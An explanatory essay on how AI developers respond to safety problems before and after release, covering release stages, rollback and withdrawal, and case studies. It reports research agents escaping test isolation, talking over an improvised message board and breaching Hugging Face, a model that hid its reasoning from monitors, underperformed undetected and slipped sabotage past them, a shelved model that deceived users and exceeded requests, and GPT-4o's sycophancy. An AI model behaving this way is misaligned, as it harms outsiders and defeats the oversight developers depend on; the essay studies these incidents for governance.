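# Responding to AI safety problems before and after a model is released

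## What counts as a prerelease finding, a release and a safety incident?

An AI safety problem is a dangerous ability or behaviour in an AI model, such as skill at breaking into computers or a tendency to get round the limits its operators set. A company may discover one while the model is still in its laboratory, after the public has begun using it over the internet, or after thousands of people have downloaded copies. What the company can do about the problem differs greatly between these situations. People disagree about whether what it should do also differs, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a model physically is and what happens when a company releases one.

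### The parts of a running AI service

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *weights* are the numbers that record those strengths. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the network's outputs are good enough, and afterwards they contain nearly everything the model has learned. They are stored as a set of very large files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to go through someone who can.

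The public rarely uses a model's weights without other software around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the *system* built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The operator can change much of that software without changing the weights.

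The simplest part to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's input. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025), xAI blamed an outdated instruction mistakenly included in the system prompt and said the underlying model was not the cause. xAI had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it was right, fixing the problem only required deleting some text.

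The same model weights can be more or less dangerous depending on the filters, routing and account access the operator puts around them. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, have the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public product, has filters called classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a question on a topic such as cybersecurity or biology, the service routes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity filters, but account access is limited to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

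A *safeguard* is anything that limits harmful behaviour, such as a filter or an account check. Another common safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which changes the weights themselves. Someone who obtains the weights therefore gets a model with refusal training but without the filters, monitoring or account checks.

### Release as a series of steps

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The most important facts about each level for deciding how to respond to a danger are who holds copies of the weights and who can switch the model off.

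During training, the developer holds the copies of the model, on its own machines or rented ones, and can stop the model by stopping the run. More than one version already exists at this stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, describes "snapshots" taken at various points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) A copy could be stolen even during training, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

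The next stage is *internal use*, when the developer uses the model for its own research, coding or testing. The industry also calls this "internal deployment", so a model can be deployed without being released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that models often run with fewer restrictions at this stage than they ever will in public. Staff may use helpful-only versions, rewrite the system prompt, give the model access to private code or let it launch training runs. This stage can last for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to review its behaviour for 24 hours before opening an early version to staff on 24 February 2026, which it had never done with an earlier model. The developer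 still has all the copies, and only it can shut the model down. But nobody outside is in a position to notice when it should, because internal use generates none of the user reports, independent research or press coverage that follow a public launch.

Selected outsiders then test the model. For Mythos Preview, these testers included government organisations, and hacking, loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons were among the subjects tested. Testers can use the model without receiving a copy, over a network connection that the developer can cut. A *prerelease finding* is evidence of a dangerous capability or behaviour obtained before the developer offers the model to anyone except its testers.

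The boundary between prerelease and release is less clear for Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and largely for that reason decided not to make it generally available. In April 2026, it offered the model to a handful of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. This counts as a release, though a limited one, because those organisations were customers using the model for real work.

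Public access to a *hosted model* multiplies the number of users but hardly increases the number of copies, because the weights stay on servers that the developer or a contracted *host* controls. People use the model through a website or an app, or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). A host is a company that stores models for download or runs them for customers, whether or not it made them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' models in a service named Bedrock, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that those companies cannot access the accounts where their models run. Such a developer presumably needs the host's cooperation to shut its own model down. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026 after a suspension, it started with its own services and left access through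 AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft until later, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The last step is publishing the weights, which lets anyone download and run the *open-weight model* (DeepSeek's R1 is a well-known example) or modify it to make a *derivative*. Nobody has a list of the copies, and each holder can switch off only their own. Bengio and colleagues state that the developer cannot take the weights back.

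Many models skip steps or stop partway, and some are never released outside the company that trained them. The same weights can also be at two steps at once, as when Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone and limited Mythos 5 to a few partners.

### Release and harm are separate questions

Events in the summer of 2026 showed that accidents can happen before a model is released and that tests can take place afterwards.

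According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills in July when they got round the controls that isolated them from the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Most of this activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

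A *safety incident* is an event in which a model's behaviour or use causes harm, or comes close to it, outside a test. This event qualifies because Hugging Face was not part of the test the models were in. If the isolation had held, the same behaviour would have been a prerelease finding for OpenAI.

The opposite case, in which there was evidence of a flaw in a very widely used model but no known victim, came a month earlier. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a newly reported "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company protested that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of concern that had led to a harmful result. Anthropic had an obvious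 interest in saying so, but the order gave no details of any harm either.

Crossing the two questions gives four situations. The examples are invented.

| | No harm so far | Harm or a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not released | Testers find that an unreleased model can write a program that would shut down a water plant. | An unreleased coding model, at work inside the company, deletes a supplier's customer records. |
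| Released | A student finds a sentence that gets a public chatbot past its filters, and reports it before anyone misuses it. | A gang uses a downloaded model to trick pensioners out of their savings. |

The boundary between the columns is less clear than it looks in the table. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an AI incident now in use and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and of the European Union's AI Act require that harm has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts events in which harm nearly happened.

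California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mixes the two approaches. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require injury or other realised harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The same deception may therefore be an incident if staff catch it during ordinary work, but it is a finding if testers provoke it on purpose.

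One good reason to count near misses as incidents is that engineers can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also leave open how to count incidents. One flaw that causes trouble in a thousand separate deployments of a model might be one incident or a thousand.

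### Withdrawal, recall, rollback and patch

Suppose a bank discovers that its phone app leaks passwords. It could remove the app from the app store. This is *withdrawal*, which ends supply to new users or downloaders but does not affect copies already installed. The bank could also disable the installed copies (*recall*), return everyone to last month's version, which did not leak (*rollback*), or correct the fault while the app stays available (*patch*).

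Withdrawing a hosted model also recalls it, because users never had a copy and switching off the servers ends both new supply and existing use. On 12 June, for example, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its statement, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw. "Recalling" is acceptable in everyday speech, although customers had nothing to return, and product law defines recall and withdrawal more strictly.

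A patch can leave the model's weights unchanged. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported jailbreak. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding. A rollback can also be partial, as when only biology questions go to Opus 4.8 and the newer model still answers everything else.

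*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists milder measures than these, such as blocking particular users and capping the number of outputs per hour, but it covers only models whose access the developer or another supplier still controls. The developer of an open-weight model can remove the files from its own page or publish a patched version beside the old one, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded or make anyone install the patch.

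### The same evidence on two different days

Testers at two companies might each find that, with a little coaxing, their company's model will plan and carry out a break-in at a hospital's computer network. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used either model this way. One company planned to launch next month and can postpone. The other launched last month, so customers already rely on its model, and a few may want to use it to attack a hospital. If that company published the weights, it also can no longer control the copies.

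To isolate the effect of release, the comparison has to be between cases in which no harm has occurred. A company that moves faster after a hospital loses power is reacting to new evidence, so its response is little help in judging whether release alone should have made it hurry. The question is whether, given the same evidence of danger, a model's release should change whom the developer must tell, what it must do, how quickly it must act and which remedies it should choose.

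## What can a developer do about a model it has not released?

A company has the most freedom to respond to a dangerous ability in its model if it finds the ability before launch. No customer depends on the model yet, and the company can reverse almost any decision. But holding a model back costs money and takes time, and it does not always keep outsiders safe, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

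### The options and their costs

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model that is good at hacking can do serious harm if criminals misuse it or if it takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Postponing the launch keeps the model away from criminals unless they steal it, but it doesn't prevent unrequested actions if the company's own staff keep running the model. The right choice therefore depends on which danger the tests revealed.

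| Option | What it changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | Users get the model later. | Lost revenue, and lost ground to competitors. |
| Retrain | The model's weights change, and with luck its behaviour does too. | Computing power, staff time and a new round of tests, with no guarantee of success. |
| Add safeguards | Filters, monitoring and account checks catch some of the harm. | Running costs, and interruptions to harmless work. |
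| Release to a few | Only customers whom the company has vetted can use the model. | Fewer sales. Honest people outside the group go without. |
| Keep internal | Only staff use the model. | No sales and few outside eyes. Accidents inside the company can still happen. |
| Stop internal use | Nobody runs the model, for a while or for good. | Delays to research that relied on it. |
| Lock away the weights | The files sit encrypted in storage that very few people can open. | Researchers lose the model, even for studying what went wrong. |

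Companies usually combine several of these measures, and they rarely publish how many resources the measures require. One exception is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in which OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI adds that the figure varies a lot between kinds of work.

A developer can stop using a model internally for a short time. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described pausing a prerelease model that had escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code.

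Retraining is the only option in the table that can remove a fault at its source. But the developer has to judge the result by testing, and a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test.

### The August slowdown

Astra is OpenAI's most capable line of models, and Sol is a cheaper line for everyday work. In the first week of August 2026, tests of the first Astra model, then unreleased, showed a jump in its ability to write software and attack computers.

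The highest rating for hacking in OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, is "Critical". A model can earn that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only the goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

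OpenAI thus acted before it had proof. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights. Other work on Astra continued. OpenAI also began to monitor everything the model did with software tools during training and tests, and promised to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations examine the model. By 18 August some training and testing met the new requirements, but OpenAI still had a significant number of jobs on hold and was moving safety research to the new environments first.

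Another pause overlapped with this one but had a different cause. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI restarted its largest run only on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures.

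Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's delay of Astra might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking skills. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April for much the same reason, so the claim depends on what counts as slowing. OpenAI's decision was unusual mainly because it also held up work inside the company. OpenAI released the model only 27 days after the warning.

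### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical standard. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by human experts, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

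OpenAI's policy allows it to release a model rated Critical if it judges that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra to the public with restrictions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI planned to extend them later to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse more. Against prompts designed to bypass its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters outside the model must catch the rest. These safeguards sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. If the monitoring system flags what Astra is doing for a ChatGPT user, the user may get a chance to review the action. If a customer's program is using Astra through the API,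 the system stops the task.

Tests of the model's own conduct were also encouraging. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and placed a "honeypot" beside them, a target that a model could attack instead of solving the problem. Sol, tested without the safeguards of its public version, attacked the honeypot in 56% of the tests, while Astra never attacked it.

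OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch disclosed one result that was worse than Sol's: Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Models of this kind write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act, and OpenAI uses monitors to check this text for signs of misconduct. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to hide its actions, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors.

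OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That argument is somewhat persuasive, but the flag count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model whose reasoning reveals less might collect fewer flags without behaving any better. The honeypot result is stronger evidence because an attack on a planted target leaves traces regardless of what the model writes about it, although a model may also leave the target alone because it looks like a trap. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed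 failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### Why OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch the next model in the line, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, a few hours after the Wall Street Journal broke the news. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

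Jain compared the model with the one already on sale. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and one on reporting the actions it had taken. Each fault makes the other more dangerous. For example, if a coding agent deletes a folder it had no permission to touch and then reports that it only tidied up, the user does not know that there is anything to restore.

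OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest and less obedient. OpenAI calls the model's own good behaviour its primary protection and monitoring an additional layer, which probably explains the different decisions. By that ranking, a model that misbehaves more is a worse problem than one that is harder to monitor.

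Cancelling the release was probably also less disruptive than withdrawing a product, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and only missed an upgrade. But Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as in users' hands. Cancelling a launch does not make a model safe inside the company if staff keep using it.

OpenAI continued with a different model from the 6.1 generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published its system card on 26 October in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model was tested on whether it respects warnings, leaves honeypots alone and deals honestly with users.

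GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI was at least testing the new model for a form of the dishonesty it had objected to in GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have retrained the rejected model or trained an earlier version differently. Either would fit the dates.

Better behavior would not make GPT-6.2 Astra less capable of harm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking, as it had GPT-6 Astra, and High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below High in that category.

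### How an unreleased model harmed outsiders

OpenAI had trained the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in to be persistent and to work in teams. Only a few staff used it. OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards in its tests to measure the most the model could do.

The test was ExploitGym, which has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these may be impossible. Copies of the prototype worked as agents, meaning they could use software tools and act on their own. They rarely gave up on the unsolved problems and instead looked for the answers outside the test.

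The first signs came weeks earlier, in late May. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages with others on an improvised message board. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but those on call advised that the run could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

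On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, causing an outage. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' access. It rebuilt the service, repaired the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained a limited amount of other private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator powers over several groups of machines. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used an account at another service.

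Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI did not start investigating and shutting down the tests until 19 July, after an alarm about its own network. On 20 July it compared findings with Hugging Face, realised that its models were probably responsible and told the company so. It told the public on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI discovered the break-in a week after it happened.

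OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to stop the prototype before it reached Hugging Face: in late May, on 27 June and between 5 and 7 July. Stopping would have done little harm, since the model had no customers and only a test would have been delayed. These chances are easier to recognise in hindsight, because security teams receive many false alarms, but some of OpenAI's staff already knew the important facts. One team had noticed the messages in May and another had traced them in June, yet the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not appreciate what the message board meant.

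The repair in early July also shows how a company can choose the wrong remedy. OpenAI treated the problem as a fault in its network, fixed the network and returned the same model to it. The model had learned to look for ways around restrictions during training, where this was sometimes rewarded, and it soon found another way around them.

On 27 June the tests continued because nobody had shown that they needed to stop. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff receive the most serious alarms at any hour and should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building tools to shut down tests across its whole network, and has begun to define who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

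OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but by then the company had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this sort of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how soon they would catch a different kind of accident.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said the incident proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He has an interest in that conclusion, since his business depends on openness. But he has a point about detection, because the victim was the first company to notice the break-in and make it public.

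### One model locked away, the other still on sale

OpenAI began to take the prototype out of use once it understood what had happened. According to its technical report, by 23 July it had shut down all known work with that family of research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. A day later it found another version from the same family, which had seen little use, and shut that down too.

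Although every copy was on its own systems, OpenAI needed nine days after making the connection with Hugging Face to find the last known version. It moved the files to isolated storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using and began to replace the encryption keys. Deleting the weights would have prevented anyone from later stealing them or unwisely reviving the models. OpenAI presumably chose encryption because it preserves the evidence, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were studying the models' behaviour at the time.

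GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role in the break-in. One Sol agent repeated an attack devised by the prototype and ran commands on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public collection. These agents ran in the same tests with reduced safeguards, but Sol was also a commercial product and stayed on the market.

OpenAI even widened Sol's use on 6 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that month's updates, describes a new version of Sol for ChatGPT with the same safeguards as the original release. Codex, the company's coding product, and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI did change how it handles Sol inside the laboratory. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought in all reinforcement learning and testing that gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. The action plan in OpenAI's technical report covers research infrastructure, monitoring,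 training and incident response, but includes no pause or new limit for the public version. Later in September the company released a successor, GPT-6 Sol, trained with methods similar to Astra's, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*.

OpenAI had an argument for leaving the public version alone. In a test it designed after the incident, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked. The company described some of this work as preliminary, and it had an interest in the outcome. Still, it makes sense that Sol would be safer as a product than in a test with its safeguards off.

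OpenAI may have been more lenient with Sol because the public was using it, but it also had two other reasons to be harder on the prototype. The prototype had done most of the damage, and it had no public version with tested safeguards that OpenAI could fall back on. It is impossible to tell from this case how much each reason counted.

Astra is also more closely connected to the incident than OpenAI's announcements suggest. OpenAI stressed that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but its technical report describes another internal model from the same family that regained administrator powers in part of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. OpenAI pointed out that this model had different later-stage training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to test Astra separately instead of condemning the whole family, and Astra's clean record on the honeypot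 test counts in its favour.

### Similar accidents at other companies

Tests at Meta, as well as OpenAI, have affected real systems. In the summer of 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

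In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. The police were less troubled by its content than by the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Haiku 4.5 is a small model that customers had been using since 2025, so keeping dangerous new models off the market would not have prevented this accident. The accident required only an ordinary model with access to real websites. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from the tests but makes the tests less like the work customers give these models, so some faults may now go unnoticed until after release.

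## What can a developer do about a model it hosts for the public?

Some faults appear only once the public is using a model. A developer that hosts the model can still change it or withdraw it for everyone within hours or days. The developer has nearly all the options it had before launch, but each can now interrupt someone's work.

### From a blocked account to a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues designed their framework for dangers that a developer's tests miss. They expect tests to miss some, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Home-made agents that used to stall after a few minutes now keep running, and an opposition movement uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers such as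 emergency services. It lifts the cap again months later, after identifying the culprits.

They call such measures deployment corrections and sort them into five groups, which run roughly from mild to severe.

| Correction | Examples | What the developer needs to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block an abuser's account, or admit only customers on an approved list. | Checks on who the customers are, and the approved list itself. |
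| Limit volume | Cap the prompts each user can send per hour. | Meters on use, and a list of customers whom a cap would endanger. |
| Limit abilities | Filter outputs, or shorten the text the model can take in at once. | Working filters, and tests that show whether a repair has broken something else. |
| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off the model's access to the web. | Contracts that allow this, and some knowledge of what customers do with the model. |
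| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut the power to its servers or destroy the weights. | Substitutes for customers who cannot wait, and someone on duty with the authority to act. |

The order is approximate because the same restriction affects products differently. Losing web access would ruin a research assistant but hardly affect a translation tool. The table has no separate row for rollback because O'Brien and colleagues treat an earlier model mainly as something for customers to fall back on. Rolling back only helps if the earlier model lacks the fault, so a shutdown may have to include several versions.

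Harm can also happen faster than many companies can meet to discuss it. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want some corrections to start automatically. But an oversensitive trigger cuts off users unnecessarily, and staff who get too many false alarms stop believing them. As a compromise, the researchers propose a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering, and a high one for a shutdown. They also point to Toyota, where any worker on the production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

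A contract that guarantees customers a minimum uptime gives the developer a financial reason to bring a dangerous model back early. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts include an exception for emergencies and the developer's right to restrict the model.

### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported users' complaints that it supported even delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

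OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched the reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. On 29 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback had reached all free users and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

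Changing the prompt first made sense because it needs no training. Anthropic (2026) lists the same stopgap among plans it first published in 2024 for dealing with new jailbreaks. Staff would retrain the filters and, if a patch was not ready, adjust the model's prompt in the meantime. The method's weakness is that a prompt has to work against whatever the model learned in training.

In this case the fault did come from training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

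OpenAI could have stopped the update before launch. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, but some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' vague unease and launched the update. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote afterwards. The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it largely measured whether people liked the model, and a flattering model scores well on that measure.

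OpenAI then promised six changes to its procedures. Five concern testing and approval, including a commitment to block a launch over problems such as deception even when the measurements look good. Its refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 fits that commitment. The sixth is to announce even subtle updates, which OpenAI had not done this time. None of the six covers when OpenAI should roll a model back, or how fast.

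### How xAI corrected Grok

xAI's problem in July 2025 was more visible, because Grok posts its answers publicly on X. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company also updated some of the code behind Grok. The next morning its staff noticed that something was wrong with the replies. Grok went on to praise Hitler, sometimes without any prompting.

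xAI tried several corrections that day. It began deleting posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. In the evening it stopped Grok's replies on X. People could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, so this was a partial shutdown. By xAI's account the faulty update had been live for 16 hours.

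Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Staff ran experiments to find which outdated instructions had caused the behavior, and they blamed three passages. One of these told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to echo any hate speech already in the thread. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

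xAI had said that the underlying model was not the cause, but its owner was less reassuring. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He expected the next foundation model to be much better. Musk was complaining about Grok's political tone in general, so both accounts may be partly true. The old instructions could have set off the behaviour while the weights made it easy to set off.

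Within days, xAI had to adjust the prompts again. Its new model, Grok 4, has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes xAI's explanation on his blog. The first fix could not remove the jokes and news stories about the incident from the web, where a model that can search may find them.

### What removal costs the people who depend on a model

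OpenAI and xAI were both undoing changes that were only days old, so hardly anyone had come to rely on them. O'Brien and colleagues noticed the same about two models withdrawn earlier, Microsoft's chatbot Tay (after 16 hours) and Meta's science model Galactica (after three days). They worried that companies would hesitate longer once other products depended on their models.

GPT-4o later became the best-known example of such dependence. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and people protested again.

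The distress was real, and a developer that withdraws a model should expect it and give people notice where it can. But the protests are poor evidence that the model was good for the people protesting, since users had also liked the version that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. A habit of agreeing with people can make a model both more harmful and harder to withdraw. OpenAI could give in to the protests in August because it had not removed GPT-4o as an emergency safety measure, but it could not have done so if the model had been helping people make weapons.

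Replacing or correcting a model causes mostly practical problems for businesses. Suppose an insurer has spent months writing prompts for one version of a model and checking that it reads claim forms correctly. A newer version may be better overall but still put the date of the accident in the wrong field, so the insurer has to test everything again. Even a mild correction can break a product. If the developer reduces the maximum input length, for example, any prompt over the new limit stops working.

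Some developers therefore let customers "pin" a version, which means choosing one that will not change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that five of the nine developers it examined document how to do this. Pinning protects the insurer from unexpected changes, but it also keeps a flawed version in use. The developer can put a new filter in front of that version, but cannot retrain it without breaking the promise not to change it.

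Hosts can also keep offering a model after its developer has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models about eleven months before AWS was due to. This overlap gives customers time to move off an old model that nobody considers dangerous, but it would also leave a model on sale when its developer had withdrawn it in an emergency.

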